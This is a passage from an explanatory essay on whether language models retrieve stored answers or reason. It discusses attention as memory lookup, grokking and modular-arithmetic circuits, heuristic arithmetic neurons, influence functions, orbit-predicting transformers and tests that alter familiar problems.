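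Suppose the memory holds the patterns (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the query is (0.9, 0.3). The scores are 0.9 and 0.3. With β = 1, softmax compares e^0.9 ≈ 2.46 with e^0.3 ≈ 1.35, so the first pattern gets 2.46/3.81 ≈ 0.65 of the weight. With β = 10, the scores become 9 and 3, and the first pattern gets about 400 times as much weight as the second. One can also repeat the process, using the result as the next query.

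| β | Weight on (1, 0) | Weight on (0, 1) | After one step | After many steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.35 | (0.65, 0.35) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| 10 | 0.998 | 0.002 | (0.998, 0.002) | (0.99995, 0.00005) |

The same rule produces a blend or a near-perfect copy, depending on how sharply it separates the scores. It never produces an exact copy, because softmax gives every pattern some weight. *Sparse and Structured Hopfield Networks* (Santos, Niculae and colleagues, 2024) replaces softmax with functions that can set small weights to zero. With one of these functions, the query in the example retrieves exactly (1, 0) in a single step for any β above about 1.67.

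Ramsauer and colleagues showed that their rule is equivalent to attention, the mechanism by which a transformer relates the tokens of a text to one another. (The transformer is the network design behind most large language models.) Each layer contains several attention heads. A head multiplies the numbers that represent each token by learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value, then computes

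softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where Q, K and V collect the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and d is the length of a key. The keys act as the stored patterns and 1/√d acts as β. Because the values are separate from the keys, a head can match on one feature and return another, much as a clerk looks down a list for a surname in order to read off the date of birth. When Ramsauer and colleagues examined transformers in these terms, they found that heads in the first layers mostly average over all the patterns, while heads in higher layers average over smaller groups. So even inside the mechanism that most resembles a memory search, blending is common.

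The patterns in X come from the present context, so the equivalence does not mean that a language model searches its training data whenever it answers. When the widow writes about Portugal, the patterns represent the words of her letter, any documents that the harness has added and the reply so far. Last year's letters are not in X unless somebody has put them into the context. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026) accordingly describes attention as a way to retrieve from long contexts. Training supplies the matrices, which determine what counts as similar and what a head returns. Reasoning also needs this kind of retrieval, since a clerk who works out the widow's entitlement from the rules still has to find the country in her letter.

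What the model learned about Portugal in training is in its weights, and much of it is probably in the feed-forward layers that alternate with the attention layers. A feed-forward layer processes each token's numbers separately. In its simplest form it computes

output = V f(K x)

where x represents the token after attention has added information from the rest of the context. Each row of K acts as a key, which the layer compares with x. The function f suppresses low scores, and the layer adds up the columns of V in proportion to the scores that remain. Researchers call such layers key-value memories because the calculation resembles that of attention, except that here training has fixed the keys and values, and the scores don't have to add up to one. One key might give a high score when the text is about the capital of Portugal, for example, and the matching value would then raise the probability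 of "Lisbon".

Real networks are less tidy than this example and tend to spread a fact over many keys. More importantly, each layer's output becomes part of the next layer's input, so the result of one lookup affects what the next one matches. Levesque's pamphlet chains lookups in the same way, and the person following it is adding. So even if every layer of a transformer performs a kind of lookup, the model as a whole may do more than retrieve.

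Induction heads are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. For example, a text might contain the invented words "ghanc zawk", each a single token, and later repeat "ghanc". A head in an early layer adds information about the previous token to each token's numbers, so the numbers for "zawk" include the information that "ghanc" came before it. When the model reaches the second "ghanc", an induction head in a later layer searches for a token with that information, finds "zawk" and raises the probability that "zawk" comes next. This works even if the model never saw either word in training, because its weights hold a copying procedure that works for any pair. A program that stores a name and inserts it later does something similar, but no programmer wrote the model's procedure, which it learned in training.

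### Text without its content words

A model can match patterns even when most of the words are unfamiliar. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) replaced most of the nouns, verbs and other content words in ordinary passages with invented ones, but kept the word order, the small grammatical words and endings such as -ed and -ing. "He dragged a second chair" became "He dwushed a ghanc zawk". Nobody could recover the meaning of that sentence on its own, but when it appeared in a paragraph of similar nonsense, a model translated it as "He dragged a spare chair", even though the original text was unpublished.

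Human readers often get hints from invented words themselves, as when Lewis Carroll's "slithy" suggests "slimy" and "lithe". Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas tried to avoid such resemblances. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) also reports that language models are much less sensitive than people to the parts of made-up words. The models must therefore have relied mainly on how the words were arranged.

Some of the results are plainly retrieval. The researchers replaced nearly all the distinctive words in the first verse of Carroll's "Jabberwocky" with BLANK, and models still identified the poem. It is famous enough for a model to have stored it, and the model can find it from the remaining "did", "and" and "in the".

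A passage about American law is harder to classify. The original explains that federal law overrides state law, using a Massachusetts law about hearing aid labels as its example. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro recovered the legal principle from the nonsense version but made the labels about cigarettes. Since the passage had already appeared in a published paper, it may have been in the training data. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas report that no model ever mentioned hearing aids, and take this as a sign that the models reconstructed the text rather than retrieving it whole. But rebuilding a typical passage from many similar ones is what Kambhampati means by approximate retrieval, so the result is evidence against a stored copy of the passage but not against his claim.

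They also used a sports article on the day it appeared, so Gemini couldn't have stored a copy. The article argued that the Pittsburgh Steelers were paying for a player at his peak. The disguised version kept the numbers 88 and 884, and Gemini correctly produced "88 receptions for 884 yards". It also recovered the twelve-million-dollar contract, but it changed the teams to the Giants and the Eagles and didn't recover the argument. In the original, the player had an excellent year, *but* one shouldn't forget the seven mediocre years before it. In Gemini's version, one shouldn't forget the earlier seasons of "steady growth". Gemini kept the word "but", which should introduce something worse than an excellent year, and followed it with a phrase that is common in sports writing and doesn't fit the sentence.

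In another example, the model was more sensitive to the particular case. A Reddit user had asked whether a Dutch breakfast bacon was safe to eat raw. OpenAI's o3 turned the disguised post into a question about the flavouring MSG in a Chinese grocery. When the researchers restored one word, "Netherlands", the whole translation changed. The product became Dutch smoked beef, and the writer, who had searched "Google and Wikipedia" in the first version, now searched in English and Dutch, as in the original. A system that reasons should revise related details in this way when one detail changes. But matching by similarity could also explain the revision, because the new word makes different stored patterns the closest match.

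These are selected examples. The paper adds a rough measure of similarity for 150 other passages and leaves the full results for later. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) sets a related task in which models have to write a story in English, replacing either the content words or the grammatical words with invented ones.

Whether such matching is still retrieval depends on what the model has stored. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas draw on the linguist Adele Goldberg, who describes a language as a stock of patterns. These range from fixed idioms ("kick the bucket") through phrases with a gap ("jog ___ memory") to bare sentence forms (a subject, a verb and two objects). Recognizing an idiom is retrieval in the ordinary sense. But if using a sentence form also counts, then every grammatical sentence is retrieved, and the word no longer distinguishes one way of answering from another. A stricter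 definition would limit "retrieval" to cases where the stored pattern also supplies the content, as with the "steady growth". When the content comes from the present text, as with the 88 receptions, the model is applying a general pattern to a new case.

### A sum over the training examples

Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, has argued that neural networks match inputs to their training data however abstract the results may look. In *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (2020), he compares networks with an older type of program that keeps its training examples and answers a query by comparing it with each of them. Domingos, in *Deep Networks Are Kernel Machines*, gives the formula for such a program as

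y = g(Σ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ) + b)

Here x is the query, the xᵢ are the training examples, K measures how similar two inputs are, and aᵢ is the weight of example xᵢ. b is a constant, and g is an optional final step.

A network keeps only its weights and discards the examples, but the examples shaped those weights through gradient descent, which adjusts them slightly after each comparison with the training data. An adjustment that improves the answer to xᵢ also shifts the answer to x if the two answers depend on the same weights in similar ways. The size of the shift is the error on xᵢ multiplied by this overlap. The network's final answer to x therefore equals its initial answer plus a sum of these shifts over the training examples, in which each example counts according to its overlap with x. Domingos treats the accumulated overlap as the similarity K and calls the weights "a superposition of the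 training examples".

Domingos's formula doesn't distinguish a system that has found a rule from one that can only handle cases close to its examples. *Can neural networks extrapolate?* (2022) discusses the theorem in connection with whether networks can handle inputs unlike their training data. A model with one weight shows that a sum over examples can do so. The model computes y = wx, starts with w = 0, and is trained on two examples, 1 → 2 and 2 → 4. Gradient descent arrives at w = 2. The similarity of two inputs is their product, and the examples end up with weights 0.4 and 0.8. For the query 100, the sum is 0.4 × (1 × 100) + 0.8 × (2 × 100) = 200, which is correct, although 100 is far from both 1 and 2. The model has learned to double numbers, and its answer is also exactly a similarity-weighted sum over its training examples.

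The main technical reply is that K itself depends on what the network learns. In an ordinary kernel machine, somebody chooses the similarity function before training, and the weights aᵢ are the same for every query. In a network, the overlap between two inputs changes as the network's weights change, and the aᵢ depend on the query. Two sentences with no overlap in an untrained network may overlap heavily once it has learned what they share. The formula therefore includes whatever abstractions the network has learned, but only implicitly, through the similarity function. The network behaves like an ordinary kernel machine only if training barely changes these overlaps, for example because the weights started close to a solution.

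Domingos's sum also describes how training produced the weights, not what the network does when it runs. Calculating it requires every training example and a record of the weights throughout training. The finished model contains neither, and it could not have stored them, because it has room for only about one bit per page of training text.

### Planning problems with the names removed

The nonsense-word results make the renaming test harder to interpret, because a model that can identify "Jabberwocky" from a few grammatical words might also recognize Blocks World when every block has a meaningless name. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, found that this happens. They generated 360 new tasks from eight standard planning domains, such as moving goods by truck or pushing boxes around a grid. They gave the models each task twice,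 once with ordinary names and once with every name replaced by a random string, and checked every plan with a program.

| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planner | 234 | 234 |

GPT-4.1 failed as Kambhampati predicted, while Gemini 3.1 Pro lost less than 6% of its solutions. Gemini's written steps show that it consistently recognized four of the domains, including Blocks World, from their structure, but never identified the other four. If recognition explained its success, the random strings should have made it lose more solutions in the domains it didn't recognize. It lost seven in each group, going from 104 to 97 in the recognized domains and from 141 to 134 in the others. This comparison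 is only suggestive, because a model may recognize a domain without naming it in its written steps.

Gemini could not have retrieved the plans themselves either. The tasks were new, the Blocks World ones had up to 477 blocks, and some of the models' plans ran to several hundred steps. In Blocks World, Gemini often used a well-known strategy, which is to put every block on the table and then build the required stacks. It had very probably seen this strategy in training and may have retrieved it. But the steps depended on the particular arrangement, which nobody had written about, and Gemini had to identify correctly which blocks were free to move at each point.

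Kambhampati and colleagues say that after training on problems with checkable answers, a model produces good attempts more readily, without needing the check. They call this "compiling reasoning into retrieval". In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Kambhampati still describes these models as doing approximate retrieval, somewhere between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI replies in the same article that the company's model reasons as a human would. Kambhampati's group had taken a more favorable view in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), which treated o1 as a possible move from approximate retrieval to approximate reasoning and called it "fundamentally different in nature" from earlier models.

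The newer version of the claim is harder to test than the original. If a model can retrieve methods as well as answers, and carry them out correctly on new cases, then the reader of Levesque's pamphlet counts as only retrieving too. But Kambhampati also predicts where models will fail. He thinks they usually absorb examples of what a procedure's steps look like without learning the procedure, so their accuracy should drop once a problem needs many more steps than the problems in training did. He calls this limit the inference horizon, and grants that newer models have pushed it further out. Up to that limit, a model that has learned to carry digits and one that has absorbed enough worked sums will give the same totals. Researchers can tell them apart by setting longer sums or examining what training has built inside the network.

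## What training to predict leaves inside the model

A neural network trained to predict may store its training examples, learn the rule behind them, or learn shortcuts that usually give the right answer, like a clerk who refuses any request that mentions a country outside Europe. Its answers alone may not show which it has done, but researchers can look inside, switch off parts and see which answers change. They have found a procedure for working out the answer in some networks and a collection of shortcuts in others. One network they trained predicts the paths of planets almost perfectly but shows no sign of having learned the law of gravitation.

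### Adding on a circle

The best-studied procedure comes from modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock, so that 9 + 5 = 2 modulo 12. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on part of the table for an operation of this kind and tested them on the rest. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so the network wasn't given the order of the numbers. Trained on half the table for division modulo 97, a network got nearly all the training items right within 1,000 steps. It showed very little ability on the other half until about 100,000 steps, and came close to a perfect score only after nearly a million. Power and colleagues call such late generalization grokking. It didn't happen on a more complicated operation, x³ + xy² + y, where the networks only memorized the training items, even with 95% of the table to learn from.

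Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums modulo 113 and worked out what it had learned to do. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it got nearly all the other sums right as well.

The network turns each number into a point on a circle. The number a goes to the angle wa, where w is k/113 of a full turn and k is a whole number, and the network represents the point by its coordinates, cos(wa) and sin(wa). To add a and b, it has to add two angles, which it can do by multiplying coordinates:

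cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

It then gives every possible answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

which reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the correct sum.

For example, 50 + 80 is 130, or 17 modulo 113. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed used 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 as values of k. With k = 14, each step from one number to the next is a turn of about 44.6°, so 50 lies at 70.1° and 80 at 328.1°, ignoring full turns. The first identity gives 0.341 × 0.849 − 0.940 × (−0.528) ≈ 0.786, which is the cosine of 38.2°, the angle at which 17 lies.

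One circle isn't enough, because 25 is only 3.2° from 17 on it and scores 0.998. But on the circle for k = 35, 25 is almost opposite 17 and scores −0.99. If all five circles count equally, 17 gets a total of 5 and 25 gets about 1.4.

Several tests support this account. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from the network, its accuracy fell to chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved it. Replacing the network's output with the best-fitting sum of five cosines also lowered the loss on unseen sums. So the trigonometric formula describes the network's behavior well, and most of what it leaves out seems to be noise.

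They also tracked how the procedure developed. The network first memorized the training sums. It then gradually built the circles, but its score on unseen sums stayed low because the memorized entries still interfered. The score jumped only after weight decay, a setting that constantly shrinks the weights, had removed those entries. Without something like weight decay, their networks did not grok. Weight decay can't be the whole explanation, though, since Power and colleagues didn't use it in the run that took nearly a million steps.

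Levesque judges whether someone has learned to add by how easily their procedure extends to other sums. This network correctly answers almost 9,000 sums that were not in its training data, which a store of cases could not do. It has a real procedure, but only for a very small domain, since its circles represent only 113 numbers and it can't add three numbers at once.

*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that a network trained to multiply modulo a prime also works by adding, after replacing each number with a logarithm. Modulo 7, for instance, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, with 2 = 3² and 6 = 3³. To multiply 2 by 6, one adds the exponents and gets 3⁵, which equals 5 modulo 7, the same remainder that 12 leaves. Earlier researchers had looked for a regular pattern with the numbers in their usual order. Seen that way, the networks seemed to use all frequencies at once, which suggested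 a messier method. The pattern appears only when the numbers are ordered by their logarithms. A network that looks like a jumble of stored cases may therefore follow a procedure that nobody has yet found the right way to display.

The task a network is trained on doesn't determine the procedure it learns. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which different training settings led networks to learn different mechanisms for modular addition.

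### When a network memorizes first

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) describes a network of this kind as having two sets of circuits, one that memorizes and one that generalizes, and hypothesizes that the rest of the network has little effect on the loss. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, found that many networks with enough room to memorize their training data don't memorize it first.

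Researchers trained small transformers of many sizes on modular division and measured how long they took to generalize and to memorize. Generalization time was the number of passes through the training data a network needed to reach 99% accuracy on unseen problems. To measure memorization time, they trained the same network on an equal amount of data with random answers, which it could only memorize. The smallest networks did neither within the time allowed. Somewhat larger ones generalized sooner than they could have memorized, with no delay, even when they had more than enough capacity to store the training set. The largest networks could memorize faster than they could generalize, and they showed grokking, in which a network generalizes only some time after it has memorized the training data.

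The memorization time depended almost entirely on f, the fraction of the network's estimated capacity that the data would fill:

memorization time ≈ 12.07 e^(11.1 f)

Memorizing takes about 3,100 passes if the data would fill half the network's capacity, and about 37 if they would fill a tenth. Generalization time also falls as networks grow, but less steeply, so beyond a certain size networks memorize before they generalize. The size at which the two times cross predicts where grokking begins, although with a consistent offset. Song and Ye also used their formulas to predict that for primes above about 168, where the tables are larger, no network size would produce grokking consistently. At 197 and 199, none of the sizes they tried showed a delay in all ten runs.

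So whether a network memorizes its data before it learns a procedure depends on how large the network is relative to that data. Language models train on far more text than they can store, so memorizing all of it ought to be a slow way to learn. But web text doesn't follow one rule as a division table does, and some passages appear in it thousands of times, so these formulas can't be used to predict what a language model will do with any particular page.

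### Sums by rules of thumb

A language model encounters arithmetic scattered through shopping receipts, textbooks and football results, among all the other human writing it is trained to predict. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined what this training leaves inside several models, chiefly Llama 3 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights. Llama 3 8B treats each whole number up to 1,000 as a single token, so when it reads "226 − 68 =" it has to produce 158 in one pass, without writing out intermediate steps.

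Researchers looked for the parts of the model that matter for arithmetic by running it on one problem and replacing a single component's output with what that component had produced for a different problem. They then recorded how far the probability of the answer shifted. A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the final position. Feed-forward layers in the second half of the model then produce the answer, and about 200 neurons (key-value pairs) in each layer, or 1.5%, are enough for this.

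One neuron, for example, responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the answers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when the result leaves a certain remainder after division by 5. Nikankin and colleagues call the collection a "bag of heuristics". The table below shows how four such rules could pick out 158. The first is the rule they report for this problem, and the other three are made-up examples in the same style.

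| Candidate | Between 150 and 180 | Even | Remainder 3 after division by 5 | Between 140 and 165 | Rules in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 148 | no | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
| 157 | yes | no | no | yes | 2 |
| 158 | yes | yes | yes | yes | 4 |
| 160 | yes | yes | no | yes | 3 |
| 168 | yes | yes | yes | no | 3 |

None of these rules subtracts 68 from 226, but only 158 satisfies all four.

To check that the model relies on such rules, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons that followed a given rule. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points, from about 95%, on sums to which the rule applied, and by less on other sums. The model could still answer many of the affected sums because other rules also supported the right answer. With no neurons switched off, the rules gave slightly less support to the correct answer on sums the model got wrong than on sums it got right, even though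 more rules applied to the former on average.

They also followed the rules through the training of another model, Pythia-6.9B, whose developers had published intermediate versions. The rules built up gradually from the earliest version that could do arithmetic well. The researchers found no earlier mechanism that the rules replaced, and saw nothing like the late switch from a table to a circle.

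Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found more order in the same model. They looked for groups of neurons that respond to one column of a sum, and tested each group by replacing its activity with its activity from a different sum. For 347 + 231, the model normally answers 578. When they gave the units group its activity from 261 + 512 = 773, the model answered 573. Only the last digit changed, to match the other sum. The groups for the tens and hundreds worked in the same way.

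In additions on Llama 3 8B, the transplant produced exactly the intended answer in 51% of cases for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. In the 70-billion-weight version, the figures were 24%, 15% and 33.5%. On average, about 60% of the neurons in a layer belonged to one of these groups, so the method is much less selective than that of Nikankin and colleagues, who needed 200 neurons per layer.

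The two accounts may partly describe the same thing, since some rules of thumb can be seen as pieces of a column-by-column method. Baeumel and colleagues found a neuron that responds to results between 900 and 999, and it belongs to the hundreds group. A neuron that responds to even results belongs to the units group. The rule for results between 150 and 180 fits less well because it depends on both the hundreds and the tens digits.

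Carrying tests a column method because it makes one column depend on another. Baeumel and colleagues excluded carries from their main experiments and tested them separately. They transplanted the units activity from 347 + 415 = 762, where 7 + 5 carries a 1, into 347 + 231. The model's answer shifted mainly towards 572, which has the new last digit but no carry, and much less towards 582, which includes the carry. The units group therefore seems to produce its digit without passing on the carry, which some other part of the model must handle. The method in Levesque's pamphlet works through the columns in order, using the carry from each column in the next, whereas a single pass through the model works on all the columns at once.

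In both studies, the model works out its answer from features of the numbers it is given instead of recalling a stored sum. Its method differs from the one taught in school and isn't guaranteed to work for every sum. Baeumel and colleagues also cite evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic, uses one pathway for the rough size of a sum and another for its last digit. They also cite a proposal that language models add using angles, much as the small network does modulo 113. These accounts need not conflict, because a model can contain several partial methods. All of these accounts concern answers produced without written working. A model that writes out the columns or runs a calculator gets its answer differently.

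### The documents behind an answer

One can also start from the training data and ask which documents made a particular answer more likely. The direct way would be to remove a document, train the model again and compare, but that is far too expensive to repeat for millions of documents. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used an estimate known as an influence function:

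influence = −gᵀ H⁻¹ d

Here d is the gradient of the loss on the document, which shows how changing the weights would make the model predict the document better or worse. The vector g is the gradient of the log-probability of the model's answer, and H describes how the loss curves around the trained weights. A document has a large positive influence if learning to predict it also makes the answer more likely. Domingos's sum over training examples uses the same kind of overlap between gradients, but the influence function needs only the finished model and the documents.

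Ruis and colleagues applied it to two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. They ranked 5 million documents from the training data, about 2.5 billion tokens, by their influence on each model's answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones. A factual question might be which mountain is the tallest in the world. For the mathematical questions, the models wrote out their steps as they calculated expressions such as (7 − 4) × 7, found the slope of a line through two points, or solved a linear equation.

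The 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. For mathematical questions, they contained the answer twice for the smaller model and never for the larger. However, for 13 of the 20 small calculations, the researchers found an intermediate result, such as 7 − 4 = 3, in documents outside the top 500, so the answers weren't simply missing from the sample.

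The documents that influenced the mathematical answers often showed how to solve that kind of problem. For the slope questions, they included a JavaScript function that computes the equation of a line and a multiple-choice exercise on the formula for a slope. With the larger model, at least one document explaining how to calculate a slope ranked in the top 100 for all 20 slope questions. Documents that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the others, even though the numbers were different, but documents that helped with one factual question mostly did not help with another.

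Each document also mattered less, on average, to a mathematical answer than to a factual one containing the same amount of information. The total influence on mathematical answers wasn't spread over more documents. In the larger model, the top-ranked documents accounted for a slightly greater share of the influence on mathematical answers than on factual ones, but Ruis and colleagues think this difference may be noise. They suggest, as a possible explanation, that a model may have to see a fact repeated in many places before it can memorize it.

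The main weakness is that 2.5 billion tokens are a small sample of the training data, so the models may have copied their calculations from rare documents that the sample missed. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely, because the influential documents they found were clearly relevant, and because similar-looking questions that required no calculation mostly didn't share influential documents. They also left out the effects of later training and of the attention layers, and tested only easy mathematics. For these models and problems, there is good evidence that the models learned a method from worked examples and applied it to new numbers.

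A simpler approach is to look for a signal inside the model that separates reasoning from recall. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) found that a single direction in the internal activity of a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, distinguishes mathematics problems from trivia questions with 99.75% accuracy. But a program given only the words in the questions reached 96%, so the direction may reflect little more than the topic.

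### Orbits without gravity

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus, and could predict its position. Later in the century, Isaac Newton explained the ellipses by a force that grows with the masses of the two bodies and weakens with the square of the distance between them. The same law explains tides and falling apples. It is an example of a world model, a representation of how a domain works from which many different predictions follow. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer trained to predict orbits also learns Newton's law.

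Researchers simulated 10 million sequences of planets moving around a star and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next position. To turn positions into tokens, they divided each axis into 7,000 bins, each about 2 million kilometres wide. The model's predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in orbits that weren't in its training data.

Vafa and colleagues then needed to tell whether the model had a world model or just a good method for continuing curves. Their test, the inductive bias probe, measures how a model generalizes from a few examples. So few examples always leave many possible generalizations open, and the one the model makes depends on what it has already learned.

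A counter on a row of five squares illustrates how the probe works. The counter starts on the first square and moves right (R) or left (L). The sequences R and RRL both leave it on the second square, so they have the same state, which is everything that matters for what can happen next. The experimenters label each square 0 or 1 at random, train a copy of the model on a few sequences with the labels of their final squares, and have it label other sequences. They repeat this with 100 different labellings. If the model relies on the squares, it should give R and RRL the same label every time, and it should reasonably often give different labels to sequences that end on different squares. The probe gives each behaviour a score, where 1 is perfect and 0 means that the model's labels carry no information about the squares.

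After training on legal sequences of moves, a transformer always chose a legal next move on this row, but it scored only 0.48 for treating the same square alike and 0.68 for telling squares apart. An LSTM, an older design that reads a sequence step by step and keeps a running summary, scored 0.78 and 0.92. On the board game Othello, a transformer chose legal moves 99.9% of the time but scored 0.70 and 0.62 on the corresponding measures. It was more likely to confuse two different boards if they allowed the same next moves. This would be expected if the transformer had learned only as much about the board as it needed to predict the next move.

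However, a low score on the probe doesn't mean that a model has learned nothing useful about the board. A transformer with no training on Othello scored as well as the trained one or better, with 0.71 and 0.84. But when Vafa and colleagues trained both models to identify which colour had more pieces on the board, the one already trained on Othello moves reached 96% accuracy, while the one that started from scratch reached 75%.

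For the orbits, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. The transformer did poorly here too, often making similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

Vafa and colleagues then trained the transformer further to output the force on a planet. They took five random samples of its force predictions and, on each sample, ran a program that searches for a formula to fit the numbers. In these formulas, m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them.

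| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| 1 | (sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the formulas don't include distance. When the researchers applied the same procedure to a simple predictor given the true masses, positions and velocities, they recovered Newton's law from all five samples.

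The differences between the samples show that the transformer's force predictions don't follow any one simple law. The five strange formulas aren't evidence of five laws in its weights, because a formula search always returns a formula, and if the predictions are poor, that formula will fit their errors.

The comparison is also somewhat unequal. A planet's path around a much heavier star hardly depends on the planet's own mass, but the force on the planet does, so no one could work out that force from the path alone. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by adding two force values from each test system to the extra training, which leaves only the effect of distance to work out. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where both bodies move visibly. The search then returned m₁/e^r, which still isn't Newton's law, so the failure doesn't seem to result from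 using planets much lighter than their stars.

### What made Newton's law appear

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure to choices in the model's design and changed them one at a time.

Liu and colleagues began with the bins that represent the coordinates. Each bin starts out as an unrelated token, so the model has to learn from the data that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501. They found that the original model had learned this only roughly. A circular orbit appeared in its internal representation as four fuzzy clouds. A model that can't measure distances accurately is unlikely to find a law that depends on the square of the distance. Using fewer bins helped, and so did giving the model the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

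With continuous coordinates, small errors soon grew until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew off to infinity, because the model uses each predicted position to predict the next. Vafa and colleagues had also tried continuous coordinates and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues added a little random noise to the earlier positions during training, which taught the model to recover from its own errors. With the right amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than bins at every training set size they tried.

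The model now predicted well, but it had learned something closer to Kepler than to Newton. Liu and colleagues measured how accurately a simple linear formula could recover various quantities from the model's internal activity. When the model could see the last 100 positions, the formula recovered the length and width of the ellipse with an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.998, but the force with an R² of only about 0.9. When the model could see only the last two positions, the results reversed, and R² was about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse.

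Two positions are too few to fit an ellipse by eye, but they are enough for Newton's method. The step from the previous position to the current one shows how the planet is moving, and gravity bends that motion:

next ≈ 2 × current − previous + acceleration × (time step)²

Suppose a planet circles a star at (0, 0) at a distance of 1, where the star's pull is 1, and the time step is 0.2. One step ago the planet was at (0.980, −0.199), and it is now at (1, 0). Without gravity it would continue to (1.020, 0.199). Gravity pulls it 0.04 towards the star, to (0.980, 0.199), which is the next point on its circular orbit. A model given only two positions has to calculate something like this pull, whereas one given a hundred can extend the curve.

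The model with the longer context also predicted better, because a fit to many points is less sensitive to noise. Training for accurate prediction therefore did not favor Newton's method. The force emerged clearly only when the researchers, knowing what they hoped to find, removed the information needed for curve fitting. The result shows that a transformer can learn to represent the force without anyone building in the formula, but not that it will do so without this kind of intervention.

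The result is also narrower than the title suggests. The simulated star always has the same mass, so the model can't have learned how force depends on mass. Being able to read a quantity from a network's activity doesn't prove that the network uses it. Liu and colleagues also didn't run the inductive bias probe, so nobody knows whether the model with two positions would pass that test, which the original failed.

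None of these orbit models had been trained on physics text. Vafa and colleagues also tested OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three language models from 2025 that had been. For each of five solar systems, the models were given 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. The prompt described the orbit but didn't identify the missing values as forces. Most of the predictions were poor, and the formulas fitted to the predictions didn't match Newton's law. All three models could have stated the law if asked, but that evidently wasn't enough for them to recognize it in a column of numbers.

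Newer models may do better, and the task would be much easier for one that could write and run a short program. Results from a transformer trained only on coordinates, or a network trained only on sums modulo 113, can't settle the matter for frontier systems, which were trained on physics textbooks and then on problems with checkable answers. Outside researchers usually can't examine these systems' weights, but they can change one condition in a familiar problem and see whether the answer changes as it should.

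## Familiar problems with one condition changed

In a well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The answer is that his horse is named Friday. If he leaves on Monday instead, there is nothing to solve, because Monday is three days after Friday. Someone who retrieves the old answer will still mention the horse instead of counting the days. So when an altered problem looks like a familiar one but has a different answer, a system's reply can suggest whether it retrieved the answer or worked it out from the words, even if nobody can examine its weights.

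In a 2024 study, Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues at MIT tested GPT-4 and other models on familiar problems with one condition changed. For example, they asked for sums in other number bases, such as base nine, where 25 + 37 is 63 instead of 62 because digits carry at nine instead of ten. They also swapped the starting squares of the knights and bishops in chess and asked whether an opening was legal. The models usually did better than chance on the altered tasks but clearly worse than on the familiar ones.

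Most people would also make more mistakes in base nine, so a drop like this doesn't have to come from retrieval. The test therefore needs two controls. People must attempt the same items, to show whether the difficulty is specific to models. The altered item must also be no harder in itself than the original, because even a system that had stored nothing would do worse on a harder item.

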